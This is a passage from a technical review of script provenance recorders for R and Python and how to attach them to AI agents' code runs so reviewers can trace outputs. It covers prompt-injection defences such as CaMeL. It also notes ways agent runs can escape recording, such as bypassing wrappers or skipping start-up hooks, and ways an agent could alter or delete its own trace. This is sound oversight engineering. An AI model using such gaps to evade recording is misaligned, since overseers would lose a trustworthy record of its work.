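| Procedure node | An executed statement (Operation), an argument passed to a function (Binding), the beginning or end of a block (Start, Finish), or loop passes that went unrecorded (Incomplete) | activity |
| Data node | A simple value (Data), a saved larger value (Snapshot), a file (File), a web address (URL), or a warning or error (Exception) | entity |
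| Control flow edge | The order of two procedure nodes | wasInformedBy |
| Input edge | A procedure node used some data | used |
| Output edge | A procedure node produced some data | wasGeneratedBy |

PROV's data edges point backwards, from a result to the activity that produced it. Lerner, Boose and Perez keep this direction in the file but reverse the arrows on screen, because the scientists they worked with found that more intuitive.

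The relation in the control flow row can mislead anyone who loads the file into a general PROV tool. In the standard, `wasInformedBy` implies that one activity used something the other produced, but RDataTracker uses it for any two statements that ran in sequence. A tool that followed these edges when tracing `net.csv` would wrongly include line 3 and, through it, `rates.csv`. A lineage query should therefore follow only the input and output edges.

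### Inside functions

R's `eval` runs a whole function call in one go, so RDataTracker has no opportunity to record the statements inside it. It therefore rewrites the function beforehand. Lerner, Boose and Perez give this small example:

```r
f <- function(x) {
  y <- x^2
  return(y)
}
```

RDataTracker turns it into the following, shown here with comments added:

```r
f <- function(x) {
  if (ddg.should.run.annotated("f")) {       # is recording on for f?
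    ddg.function()                           # capture the arguments
    ddg.eval("y <- x^2")                     # run this and add it to the graph
    return(ddg.return.value(ddg.eval("y")))  # capture the result
  } else {                                   # recording is off: original body
    y <- x^2
    return(y)
  }
}
```

The new version contains both a recorded and an unrecorded copy of the original body, and the `if` determines which one runs on each call. The rewriting happens in memory, so the script file doesn't change.

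Suppose the script then sets `a <- 3` and runs `b <- f(a)`. The graph would gain roughly these procedure nodes:

```
Start      b <- f(a)
Start      f(a)
Binding    x <- a        uses a (3), sets x (3)
Operation  y <- x^2      uses x (3), sets y (9)
Operation  return(y)     uses y (9), produces the return value (9)
Finish     f(a)
Operation  b <- f(a)     uses the return value (9), sets b (9)
Finish     b <- f(a)
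```

The Binding node links the caller's `a` to the function's `x`. Matching arguments to parameters is difficult because R lets a caller pass arguments by position, by name, or by an abbreviation of the name. For example, in `read.csv("mydata.csv", h = FALSE)`, `h` stands for `header`. RDataTracker passes the call to R's `match.call` function, which returns it with every argument under its full name.

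This can fail when one function receives another as an argument, as in `lapply(files, clean_file)`, which applies `clean_file` to each item in `files`. *R/Annotation_rdt.R*, a source file from RDataTracker's successor rdt, has a fallback that records the call as it appears inside `lapply`, something like `FUN(X[[i]], ...)`. That doesn't help a reviewer much.

When `f(a)` returns, the caller hasn't finished its statement, so there is no node yet to connect the result to. RDataTracker therefore keeps a table with the text of each call, its line number, the node holding the result, and whether it has already connected that result to a caller. In a statement such as `b <- f(a) + f(a)`, both calls have the same text and line number, so RDataTracker marks the first result as used to make sure it takes the second one next.

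rdt rewrites only functions that the script defines and names. According to a comment in its source code, it skips anonymous functions, such as the one in `sapply(x, function(v) v^2)`. The developers evidently had doubts about this, because the comment includes the question "Is that what we want?" Anonymous functions are very common in R, and an agent may well put a whole cleaning routine inside one. The trace would then show only the input and output lists.

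### Detail levels and snapshots

Lerner, Boose and Perez tested RDataTracker at four detail levels, combining them with various limits on the size of snapshots. In rdt, choosing a level also sets a snapshot limit:

| Detail level | Inside functions and `if` statements | Passes recorded in each loop | Snapshot limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None | No snapshots |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 10 kilobytes |
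| 2 | Yes | Up to 10 | 100 kilobytes |
| 3 | Yes | All | Complete copies |

When a loop runs past its limit, rdt switches to the loop's original code and adds a node labelled "Details Omitted". It also doesn't record functions called during the remaining passes, even if it would normally record them elsewhere in the script. The label helps keep a reviewer from mistaking the first ten passes for the whole loop.

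Users can also set these limits separately. The *prov.run* page of rdt's manual describes a `first.loop` setting for the pass on which recording begins. If a loop went wrong at row 2,000, someone could rerun the script and record only the passes around that row. Another pair of commands turns recording on or off for named functions.

Short values such as single numbers go straight into the JSON file, but tables and long lists need snapshots. If a value exceeds the size limit, the recorder saves only the beginning. Lerner, Boose and Perez point out that a few rows may be enough to check whether a formula for a new column is right. But a truncated snapshot won't show a bad value past the cutoff, and nobody can use it to restore the full table.

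Early versions recorded more by default. When running a script, RDataTracker 2.25.0 captured details inside functions, recorded one pass of each loop, and saved snapshots of up to 10 kilobytes, according to its manual page, RDocumentation's *InitSave*. rdt turns all of these off by default to keep scripts fast. Lerner, Boose and Perez advise recording more when a script gives different results each time, because a second run may not reproduce the problem. The same advice applies to agent scripts that delete files or send messages, because they may be unsafe to run twice.

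### Finding the files

The 2018 version of RDataTracker uses the text of a script to identify the files it reads and writes. It compares the functions called in each statement with a list of 22 functions that read files and another of 17 that write them. When a function matches, RDataTracker identifies the argument that holds the file name and evaluates it. It then copies the file into the folder where it keeps the trace, and records the original location, a timestamp and an MD5 hash.

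If a script reads or writes a file with a function that isn't on the lists, the graph omits that file. Suppose an agent had stored the sales in Parquet, a compressed table format, and line 1 read them with an unlisted function called `read_parquet`. The graph would still contain the statement and the value of `sales`, but no input file, so tracing `net.csv` backwards would stop at line 1. There would also be no copy of the file and no hash to show whether it had changed since. If an unlisted function wrote the results, the output file would be missing from the graph, and a reviewer who asked which files the run had produced would get an incomplete answer with no warning.

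RDataTracker can also miss calls to listed functions. At detail level 0, it examines only top-level statements, so if the script called `read.csv` inside a helper named `load_rows`, RDataTracker would find only `load_rows`, which matches no listed function. The common idiom `lapply(files, read.csv)` would probably cause problems too, because `read.csv` appears as an argument and the file names are inside `files`.

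File names that change are another weak point, because RDataTracker evaluates the file name again after the statement has run. If the script built the name from the current time, as agents often do to avoid overwriting earlier results, the second evaluation could produce a different name from the one the script used.

RDataTracker also copies `net.csv` only after line 6 has written the new version, whereas noWorkflow copies an existing file before `open` can empty it. It keeps the old contents only if an earlier statement in the same script read the file. Reversing an agent's changes to files would therefore require separate backups, taken before the script starts.

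rdtLite, the other successor, changed how files are found. As Lerner and colleagues explain, it uses R's `trace` function, which attaches extra code to an existing function so that it runs on every call. rdtLite attaches its code to basic functions such as `read.table` and `writeLines`, and this also covers any function built on top of them. `read.csv` calls `read.table`, so rdtLite would detect the file whether the call was at the top level, inside `load_rows`, or made by `lapply`.

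rdtLite still relies on a list of functions, but they are low-level ones that many others depend on. It misses functions that read files through an external library unless they are added to the list, which means changing the package. *rdtLite 1.4*, the package's change log, records one such addition, for the fast file-reading package vroom. This should also cover `read_csv` from the popular readr package, which now relies on vroom. `fread` from data.table reads files in compiled C code, so rdtLite probably misses it, and it is worth testing before recording an agent that uses it.

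### Plots, warnings and pipes

An R script usually builds a plot over several statements, opening a file with a function such as `pdf`, drawing the data, adding labels, and closing the file with `dev.off`. The drawing statements don't include the file name, because R sends their output to whichever graphics device the script opened last. RDataTracker treats each drawing statement as using the device and producing an updated version of it, which links all the statements behind a chart. It saves the finished image when it reaches `dev.off`. If an agent's script omitted that line, R would normally still write the chart when it exited, but the 2018 version of RDataTracker would have no file node for it.

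Warnings are one of the more useful things in the trace. An R error normally stops the script, so it's easy to find. A warning lets the script continue, and R may print it without identifying the statement that caused it. For example, "NAs introduced by coercion" means that R turned some text into missing values because it couldn't read it as numbers. RDataTracker attaches the warning to the statement that produced it, so a reviewer can trace the affected values through the rest of the script. It can't record the warning if the script wraps the statement in `suppressWarnings`, because R discards the warning before it reaches the recorder.

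Pipes pass the result of one function straight to the next:

```r
big <- sales %>% filter(V2 > 100) %>% arrange(V1)
```

Lerner, Boose and Perez suggested in 2018 that it might be worth recording each step of a pipe, but rdtLite records only the input, `sales`, and the output, `big`. If `big` turned out to be empty, the trace wouldn't show which step removed the rows. Agents' R code often has pipes of ten or more steps, and telling the agent to assign intermediate results to variables would make the trace much more informative.

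In this pipe, `V2` looks like a variable, but `filter` treats it as a column of `sales`. Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that rdtLite may also mistake such column names for variables, because how R interprets them depends only on the function being called. If the script had an unrelated variable called `V2`, the trace could contain a false link from it to `big`.

### rdt and rdtLite

RDataTracker is now the name of the code repository shared by rdt and rdtLite. rdt, the research tool, still rewrites functions and loops, so it keeps the four detail levels. *End-to-end-provenance/rdt*, by Boose, Lerner and colleagues, lists version 3.3, which users install from GitHub.

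rdtLite is the version that the developers recommend for most people, and the only one of the two on CRAN, the main public repository of R packages. It records files, plots, warnings and top-level statements, but not the statements inside functions, loops or `if` blocks. Lerner, Boose and colleagues (2022), in *Provenance Collector*, the rdtLite manual, give it a snapshot limit but no settings for functions or loops. The current release, 1.4, dates from August 2022. R Observatory's *rdtLite* (2022), a page that tracks the package, shows it passing CRAN's automatic checks on 12 of 14 combinations of operating system and R version, with minor notes on the other two. The package still installs and has a named maintainer, but it has had no new release in four years.

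Treating each top-level statement as a unit works well for the eight-line script above, but badly if the agent puts the same lines inside a function called `main` and ends the script with `main()`, as is common in other languages. rdtLite would then record a single statement that read three files and wrote two, and following its edges would give all six possible links, including the three false ones. rdt at level 1 or above would record the statements inside `main` separately. A loop that cleans a folder of files has the same problem in rdtLite, because every output appears to depend on every input.

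Some of rdtLite's defaults are also wrong for agents. It stores the trace in R's temporary folder, which R normally deletes when the session ends, so a script run from the command line would lose its trace unless someone sets the `prov.dir` option. It overwrites the previous trace of a script with the same name unless the user sets `overwrite = FALSE`. If the script loads a second file with R's `source` function, that whole file appears in the trace as one statement, so the guide that CRAN publishes with rdtLite recommends using `prov.source` instead.

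### R and Python compared

By default, noWorkflow 1 for Python records each call to the script's own functions, with its arguments and result, but no links between variables, while rdtLite for R records links between top-level variables but no variables inside functions. At their most detailed, noWorkflow 2 and rdt both record what happens inside the script's own functions. noWorkflow 2 also records individual expressions, so it can separate the parts of a line that rdt records as one statement.

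R largely avoids the trouble that `backup = rates` causes for recorders in Python, because `backup <- rates` behaves like a copy. A later `rates[1, 2] <- 1.00` changes `rates` but not `backup`, as a graph built from assignments would show. Agents do use some R features that behave differently. For example, the data.table package can change a table in place with its `:=` operator, which isn't one of the five operators that RDataTracker looks for.

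Like noWorkflow, rdt does not record what happens inside library functions, because it rewrites only functions defined in the user's own code. rdtLite does record which package each function came from, which can reveal a common R mistake. The `filter` function in dplyr selects rows, but R's built-in stats package has a function of the same name that smooths a series of numbers. If an agent's script didn't load dplyr, the source text would look correct, but the trace would list `filter` under stats.

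## Attaching the recorder to an agent's code runs

With both noWorkflow and RDataTracker, the person who wants the trace has to start the recorder. An agent may run dozens of scripts in a session, and it has no reason to type `now run` unless instructed. A developer could add that instruction, but a run would go unrecorded whenever the agent left out the command. It is safer to attach the recorder to the software that carries out the agent's tool calls.

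Attaching the recorder takes four steps. The developer picks the point where the recorder attaches, then closes off other routes so that every run passes through that point. Next, the developer links each trace to the tool call that caused the run and to the exact text of the script, and finally stores the traces where the agent can't write.

### Choosing an attachment point

The simplest option is to wrap the launch command. The developer writes a small program called `python3` that passes the script to noWorkflow, and puts it in the folder that the shell searches first. A second wrapper called `Rscript` can do the same for rdtLite. The agent types its usual command and gets its usual output. The wrapper must return the script's own exit code and keep the recorder's progress messages out of the output, because the agent reads the exit code and the output and may act differently if it sees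 an unexpected message.

`now run` expects a script file, so the wrapper has to save the text of a one-liner or heredoc before running it. Python looks for modules first in the current folder when it runs a one-liner, but in the script's folder when it runs a script. A saved one-liner that imports the agent's own `utils.py` would therefore fail unless the wrapper added the current folder to the search path.

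An agent can easily bypass a wrapper by accident, either by using the full path `/usr/bin/python3` or by activating a virtual environment, which puts a different `python3` first in the search order.

A hook that loads when the interpreter starts covers more cases. Python imports a `sitecustomize` module at start-up if it finds one, and the developer can start the recorder from there. This works for saved scripts, one-liners, heredocs, and Python programs started by `make` or a test runner. R has a similar site-wide profile file. Options such as `python3 -S` and `Rscript --vanilla` skip these files, and R programmers use `--vanilla` fairly often to get a clean session.

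A start-up hook suits recorders that use profilers, `sys.monitoring` or audit hooks. It suits noWorkflow 2 less well, because Python compiles the main script without going through the import system, so the hook has no simple way to rewrite the script before it is compiled. The hook also loads in every Python process, including `pip` and possibly the agent's own software, so it should stay idle unless the process belongs to a tool call.

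For notebooks, the recorder fits naturally in an extension to the kernel, the process that runs the cells and holds their variables. IPython, the usual Python kernel, lets an extension run code before and after each cell and rewrite the cell's syntax tree. The recorder can then follow a variable from the cell that created it to later cells that use it. UCSC OSPO's *[Mid-term] Capturing provenance into Data Science/Machine Learning workflows* describes early work on this for noWorkflow in 2023. A user tags a cell or a variable, and noWorkflow stores the tag with a hash of the cell's code. When an agent submits the cells, the extension could automatically tag each one with the tool call that submitted it.

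The developer can also replace the standard interpreter with one built for agent code. This gives the most control over what the recorder captures, but the agent may have to write in a restricted language.

| Attachment point | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped launch command | Runs that use the wrapped name | Full paths, virtual environments, programs that start Python themselves |
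| Hook at interpreter start | Most runs of that installation, including one-liners | Runs that skip start-up files, other installations |
| Notebook-kernel extension | Every cell, with variables from earlier cells | Shell commands and other programs that a cell starts |
| Interpreter for agent code | Every value in the code it accepts | Anything the agent runs outside it |

*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes another technique, in which a programmer writes a short label, called a Python decorator, above a function to have its calls recorded. Decorators work well on an agent's tools because developers write those. In a script the agent writes, the agent would have to add the decorators itself, so the record would again depend on its cooperation.

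For an agent that works mainly through a shell, I expect the start-up hook to miss the fewest runs. The developer can add a wrapper to get noWorkflow's finer dependency links. Removing spare copies of Python and R from the machine leaves fewer ways for code to run unrecorded. The developer can then test the setup by checking that the same two-line program produces one trace each time it is run as a saved script, as a one-liner, as a heredoc, from a new virtual environment, through `make`, and from a notebook cell, along with any other way the agent might start it.

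### Interpreters built for agent code

The best-known interpreter of this kind belongs to CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the agent then follows. CaMeL uses two language models to prevent this. One receives the user's request and writes a Python program before it has read any outside data. The other works in isolation, extracting facts from untrusted text and returning them as data. A simplified program might be:

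```python
email = read_latest_email()
address = ask_isolated_model("Who should get the minutes?", email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Minutes", body="See attached.")
```

CaMeL's interpreter attaches tags to every value. The value in `email` gets a tag for its source, the inbox. The interpreter computes `address` from `email`, so `address` inherits the tag. The subject and body come from the program's own text, so they don't have the inbox tag. Before the interpreter runs `send_email`, it checks the tags against a policy, which might require the user's approval for any recipient whose address came from an email. The tags also cover control flow, so a value can carry tags from a condition that decided whether the program assigned it.

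The same method would correctly identify the dependency links in the example script. `net` would inherit tags from `sales` and `returns` but not from `rates`. However, CaMeL accepts only a subset of Python. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that this subset has no user-defined functions. CaMeL would therefore reject the script at line 2, which defines `load`.

Security tags are also designed with different priorities from links meant for a reviewer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a small formal language for agent programs, includes a version of CaMeL's scheme and applies it to an email much like the one above. When the program calls `send_email`, the recipient is untrusted and the subject and body are trusted. The program then adds the whole message to an outgoing queue. This operation gives its result every tag in the message, so the subject and body also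 appear untrusted. In a script trace, these would be false links. The extra tags are reasonable for security, because the aim is to guarantee that untrusted data never influences a value treated as trusted, but a reviewer looking for the source of a wrong number would prefer fewer links.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out a further limit, which affects noWorkflow and RDataTracker too. CaMeL's tags disappear once a value enters the model's conversation, for example because the program printed it. Suppose an agent's first script prints total sales of 48,210 and the agent types that number into its second script:

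```python
share = 5300 / 48210
```

The trace of the second script contains 48210 as a constant with no origin. A recorder inside the interpreter cannot recover where the number came from, because it passed through the model. Searching earlier outputs for the same number may find the source, but the display should mark such a match as a guess. Telling the agent to save intermediate results to files and load them again would avoid much of the problem.

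Later proposals have moved away from recording values in Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make it hard to give strong guarantees for Python code, and recommends a special-purpose language. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, has agents write Scala 3, whose compiler can check before the run which parts of a program may use which sensitive resources. Agents can define functions freely, and the developer can use the ordinary compiler. This check may stop a program from leaking a file, but it doesn't produce a history of the run, so a reviewer would still need a separate recorder to find out which rows went into a result.

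### Tying a trace to its tool call

When an agent's software starts a command, it already has an identifier for the tool call. It can put that identifier in an environment variable, which the new process and any programs it starts will normally inherit. The recorder reads the variable and stores it with the trace. For the example script, the entry might look like this, with invented values:

```
tool call      call_0017
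command        python3 script.py
folder         /work/report
script text    SHA-256 9c4e71...
trial          b07d...
exit code      0
```

Shells and notebooks that stay open between tool calls need more care. A variable set only when the shell starts would give every later command the same identifier, so the agent's software must update the variable before each command. In a notebook, the software can send the identifier with each cell. A background process keeps the identifier of the call that started it, even if it does most of its work in response to later calls.

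Without a shared identifier, the only way to connect the two records is to compare them afterwards. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a program that does this for agents' commands and the processes the operating system reports. It searches a window of up to three seconds after the agent submits a command, looking for a process with a matching program name or matching arguments. If exactly one process matches, the program records a link and marks it as inferred. If several match, it records no link.

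This rule avoids an arbitrary choice between candidates, but it can still produce a false match. In one test, Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left a similar one, and the program could link the command to the wrong process. This could happen in practice because their portable collector checks for processes at intervals and can miss short ones. Checking every half second, it detected a process lasting about a quarter of a second in 13 of 30 runs. Many one-liners finish even faster. Wong and Chen suggest using shared identifiers instead where possible, but note that every layer of software has to pass them on. This is much easier for a developer who controls the agent's software than for someone analysing it from outside.

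*PROV-AGENT* (2025) records the agent's side of the tool call. It wraps the language model and puts decorators on the agent's tools, then links each tool call to the model response it depended on. If the tool runs code, the decorator records the script as an input and the printed text as an output. Joining this record to a script trace would let a reviewer trace a row in `net.csv` back to line 12 of the script, then to the tool call that ran the script and the model response that contained it.

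### How an agent's runs differ from a scientist's

A scientist may run one script for months, but an agent can rewrite `script.py` six times in ten minutes, so a trace that refers to the script only by name is nearly useless. noWorkflow solves this for the main script by keeping a copy of its text for each trial. *yProv4DV* (2026), a recorder for Python scripts that draw figures, saves a good minimum for agent code: the exact command, the source files (including the script's own helper modules) and the list of required packages.

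The recorder should keep failed runs as well as successful ones. Suppose the agent runs the example script, notices a mistake on line 12, corrects it and runs the script again. The second run writes new versions of both output files on lines 14 and 15, then fails on line 16 because the first run already compressed and deleted `old.csv`. If the recorder kept only successful runs, it would attribute `net.csv` to the first version of the script, although the second version wrote it. The recorder should also write to disk during the run. Agent software often stops a command that takes too long, and a recorder that saves only at the end would then lose the whole trace.

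Very short programs may define no functions. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) criticises noWorkflow because the detail of its record depends on how the programmer divided the code into functions. This criticism applies less to version 2 than to version 1's default mode, which would record only a list of unconnected library calls for a ten-line heredoc without functions.

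A notebook keeps a variable in memory even after the code that set it is edited or deleted. An agent may define `rates` in one cell, correct it in another, and then rewrite the first cell without running it again. Running the notebook's current code would then not reproduce the value in memory. The trace needs to record every cell execution with the code that ran, and clearly mark each kernel restart.

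Agents also mix languages. A Python script may clean a table, a shell command may sort it, and an R script may fit a model to it. Each recorder produces its own trace, and the traces are connected only by the files that pass between the programs. Hashes could confirm that an R script read exactly the file a Python script wrote, but noWorkflow uses SHA1 and RDataTracker uses MD5, so the same file has a different hash in each trace. Whoever joins the traces has to rehash the files with one algorithm. The sorting step would still be missing, because neither recorder captured it.

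### Keeping the record out of reach

noWorkflow creates its `.noworkflow` folder beside the script. For a scientist this is convenient, because the record moves with the project. An agent usually has permission to change anything in the project folder, so it can also change the record of its own work. This needn't be deliberate. A command that deletes untracked files to tidy up the project could remove the whole history. After that, a reviewer can't tell whether a missing trial means that nothing ran or that something deleted the trace.

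Moving the folder elsewhere on the same machine doesn't protect it from the agent's script. The recorder runs inside that script with the same permissions, so the script can write anywhere the recorder can. A manifest (a list of files and their hashes) helps only if it is stored somewhere safer than the files. Wong and Chen say that in their own system, a manifest in the same writable area as the evidence does not provide secure logging against an adversary.

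A better arrangement is to run a separate collector under a different user account. The recorder sends each event to the collector, which adds it to a file that the agent's account can't open. A simpler alternative is for the agent's software to copy the trace to a protected location after each tool call, though this protects only finished runs. With either method, later code can't alter events that have already arrived. However, the script shares a process with the recorder and could interfere with it, so neither method can guarantee that the events were true when sent. A script trace is therefore better evidence about mistakes than about deliberate concealment.

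Few developers of agent software seem to have made their traces tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of such traces.

### Comparing the folder before and after

Some developers record provenance without using the interpreter. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and records its agent's work at the level of files. Each tool call adds one line to a log. The line lists the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and each file the call read or wrote, with its SHA-256 hash.

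K-Dense BYOK can record a file directly when the agent uses a tool that specifies the file, such as the editing tool. It treats shell commands as opaque and compares the working folder before and after each one. It then labels every link between a step and a file. The label is "observed" if a tool specified the file or only one command could have made the change, "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have made it, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement. K-Dense BYOK never upgrades a "declared" link. Labels like these would help in a script trace, particularly for links that come from a learned rule or a matching number.

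For the example script, comparing the folder before and after the run would show new files `net.csv` and `rates_clean.csv`, and `old.csv.gz` in place of `old.csv`. Detecting that replacement is an advantage over noWorkflow and RDataTracker, which can't follow `gzip` into its own process. But reading a file doesn't change it, so the comparison alone can't show that the script used `sales.csv`, `returns.csv` or `rates.csv`. A reviewer would have to read the script to find out where the numbers came from.

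Brueckner and colleagues report several limits of K-Dense BYOK. It compares at most 20,000 files and doesn't hash any file over 512 megabytes, though it marks the affected steps. It misses changes to a file if the size and modification time stay the same. It also doesn't log library versions, the Python version or random seeds, so the log doesn't contain everything needed to repeat a run. It stores only a preview of tool inputs longer than 4 kilobytes, which would cut off a long program in a heredoc. However, the project folder also contains the conversation history.

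The agent has no tool for writing to this log, but it could presumably still change the log with an ordinary shell command. The log is inside the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's own permissions.

All the authors work for K-Dense Inc., which develops the software and sells a hosted research platform. Their paper compares K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks, and K-Dense BYOK scored highest. The comparison scored the files each platform delivered, not the log, so it provides no evidence of the recorder's accuracy.

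### A laboratory notebook shared with agents

*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a materials laboratory in which people and agents write to the same database. Over seven months, language-model clients made 2,043 of its 7,710 entries. The notebook stored measurement files and the numbers taken from them, but at first had no field linking a number to its file.

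Penkov and Shen traced eight studies from sample to stored number. For the six that people had recorded by hand, they compared the 26 numbers in the notebook with what its own file-reading software extracted from the attached files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. One hardness value was 14.1 gigapascals in the notebook and 8.97 when they read the file again, and they couldn't tell from the database whether the file, the software or the choice of measurement points had changed.

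The agents that recorded the other two studies made a different mistake. They put none of the results in the table meant for them, so no program could search or check the results. They had no structured place to cite sources, so they wrote the source file and job identifier for every reported number into the text description. The numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked were right.

The new version adds a source field to the tool that agents use to save a number. For a number read from a file, the field records the file, the extraction software and its version. For a calculated number, the agent names a formula and the stored inputs, and the server does the calculation. The notebook also saves choices that affect the result. For example, the calculated thickness of one coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on which two areas of the surface the user compared. An automatic check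 can later extract or calculate every number again and report any that have changed.

Agents then recorded two new studies containing 46 numbers, and all 46 passed the check. A separate script that didn't use the notebook's software reproduced 44 of them closely and the other two approximately. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Penkov and Shen developed the system themselves, the agents followed written instructions, and a check made soon afterwards with the same software on the same files ought to pass.

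The design carries over to script traces quite directly. After an analysis, an agent usually writes a report, and the numbers in it are plain text. If the report-writing tool required the agent to supply the trace and variable behind each number, a reviewer could follow the links from a sentence in the report back to the input files.

### Evidence from agent-written scripts

No published study appears to have run noWorkflow or RDataTracker on scripts that agents wrote. The closest work is *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a recorder into the Python session of a data-analysis agent.

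VeriGraph saves the session's variables before and after each piece of code runs, then compares the two to find which variables the code created or changed. It examines the syntax tree to find which variables the code read to compute each of these, and adds a dependency link from each variable read to the one computed. After line 12 of the example script, it would find the new variable `net` and add links to it from `sales` and `returns`. VeriGraph doesn't use `sys.settrace`.

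Comparing saved states could detect a change such as `rates.dropna(inplace=True)`, which a recorder that looks only for assignments would miss. But the syntax tree doesn't show which branch of an `if` statement ran, so this method can add false links.

The agent adds the links between variables and its written conclusions. It uses one command to attach a statement to an existing variable and another to derive a new statement from earlier ones. VeriGraph rejects a statement attached to a variable that doesn't exist, but it can't check at that point whether the statement describes the variable correctly.

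Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way and tested it on four collections of data-analysis tasks. They used a language model to judge what share of the claims in its answers could be recovered from the evidence it left behind. The share was 87.6%. The best of the other agents, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary Python tool, reached 78.5%, and Qwen3-8B with the same tool and no special training reached 59.5%.

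These figures describe the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the recorder, and they don't measure the accuracy of the trace. A model can also attach real variables to nearly everything it writes and still get the answer wrong. When Jin and colleagues left out one training stage, the share of supported claims rose to 95.0%, while the score on one set of questions about tables fell from 73.6 to 6.2.

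*AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs the dependencies between steps after the run, using only the log of tool calls. It acknowledges that no benchmarks with known correct answers exist for judging the quality of such a record. Wang and colleagues likewise found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from an agent's sources to its conclusions.

Such a benchmark would not be hard to build, at least for scripts. Someone could collect a few hundred scripts from agents' logs, change one number in one input file at a time, and rerun each script in a sealed environment to see which outputs change. Repeating this with several different changes would reasonably approximate the true dependency links, which could then be compared with those in the trace. The same runs would show how often a recorder makes a working script fail.

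## Comparing the script trace with the operating system's record

A developer who has attached a recorder to an agent's interpreter can also run a kernel recorder on the same machine. A reviewer then has two accounts of each run. For the example script they would contain roughly the following, leaving out the files that Python opens for its own use:

| | Operating-system graph | Script trace that follows variables |
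|---|---|---|
| Inputs | `python3` read `sales.csv`, `returns.csv` and `rates.csv` | Lines 9 to 11 loaded the same files into `sales`, `returns` and `rates` |
| In between | Nothing | Line 12 computed `net` from `sales` and `returns`, and line 13 computed `clean` from `rates` |
| Outputs | `python3` wrote `net.csv` and `rates_clean.csv` | Line 14 saved `net`, and line 15 saved `clean` |
| Compression | `python3` started `gzip`, which read `old.csv`, wrote `old.csv.gz` and deleted `old.csv` | Line 16 called `subprocess.run` with `gzip` and `old.csv` |

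### Six possible links, three true ones

The operating-system graph has a single node for the Python process, so it allows all 3 × 2 = 6 links between Python's inputs and outputs, including the three false ones. A trace that follows variables keeps only the three true links.

The number of false links grows quickly with the number of files. If an agent's script loads and cleans 20 files before writing any of its 20 outputs, the system graph allows 400 links, of which 20 are true. Even in the small example, following the edge from Python to `gzip` adds more false links. Python had read all three CSV files before it started `gzip`, so a cautious query would link each of them to `old.csv.gz` as well.

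*Layering in Provenance Systems*, by Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, describes a case from a research group at Iowa State that studied how cracks heat up under vibration. The group had stored the logs of about 400 experiments in XML files. Its Python plotting script read all the files to decide which ones to use, so PASSv2, a recorder in the operating system, linked each plot to every file. Python wrappers recorded which XML documents the script had used, but not which files those documents came from. Tracing a plot back to the right files required both records.

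### When the order of events helps

*HADES* (2024) explains that analysts who work from system events conservatively treat each input to a long-running process as a cause of every later output. Security researchers call the resulting buildup of false links dependency explosion. The order of events rules out some false links in the system graph, because a file can't contain data that the process read only after it finished writing the file. The graphs in *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), like CamFlow's, keep successive versions of each process, so an output links only to inputs that had already arrived.

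In the example script, every read comes before every write, so order removes nothing. The agent could easily have arranged the lines differently:

| Order of the work | Links the system graph allows | False links among them |
|---|---|---|
| Load all three files, then save both results | 6 | 3 |
| Finish `net.csv`, then load `rates.csv` and save `rates_clean.csv` | 5 | 2 |
| Finish `rates_clean.csv`, then load the other two files and save `net.csv` | 4 | 1 |
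| Produce each result in a separate Python process | 3 | 0 |

The order of system calls can also differ from the order of statements. Python usually holds small writes in memory until the script closes the file. The example closes each file promptly. If a script left its outputs open until the end, it would write them after all its reads, and the system graph would again allow every link.

The last row of the table suggests that a system graph works better for an agent that runs many small commands than for one that writes a single long script. Whether it does depends on how the recorder treats the shell that starts those commands. Agent-Warden, the kernel recorder from Cui and colleagues, adds an edge from a child process to its parent when the child exits, whether or not the parent used anything the child produced. A child also inherits its parent's state. If two Python processes ran one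 after the other from the same shell, a query that followed these edges could pass from the first process through the shell to the second, and the false links would return. Cui and colleagues chose to add the exit edge so that short-lived processes would stay connected to the agent, and they acknowledge that it can produce false positives.

Another remedy is to divide a long-running process into units and link each output only to inputs from the same unit. *After the Breach* (2024) calls this the traditional approach. It would suit a loop that reads one file, cleans it and writes it back on each pass, but it wouldn't help the example, which has no such loop. Treating each notebook cell as a unit would remove true links as well as false ones, because a later cell can use a variable that an earlier cell created.

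### Three ways of recording the same program

*Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture* (Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues, 2016) compares three recorders that work at different depths. One uses `strace`, a standard Linux tool that reports a program's system calls, and does not record what happens inside the program. LLVMTrace adds recording code when a developer compiles the program with LLVM, a set of compiler tools, and logs each function's arguments and return value. DataTracker works on already compiled programs. It marks data as the program reads it, carries the marks through the processor instructions that copy or combine the data, and logs the marks on whatever the program writes.

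UnixBench measures speed with tests of basic operations such as copying files and starting processes. The machine scored 720.8 without a recorder (higher is better).

| | `strace` | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can tell apart | Files | Functions | Bytes |
| False links expected | Many | Depends on what the user configures | Negligible |
| UnixBench score | 53.3 | 257.8 | 4.6 |
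| Slowdown on individual tests | 2.3 to 136 times | 0.9 to 1.7 times, apart from process creation | 12 to 2,857 times |

LLVMTrace made process creation 5,376 times slower, which accounts for much of its poor overall score. On two of the file-copying tests, the program ran slightly faster with LLVMTrace than without it, perhaps because the compilers differed. `strace` was slowest on a test that does little except make system calls. It stops the program twice for each call, and recorders built into the kernel avoid these stops.

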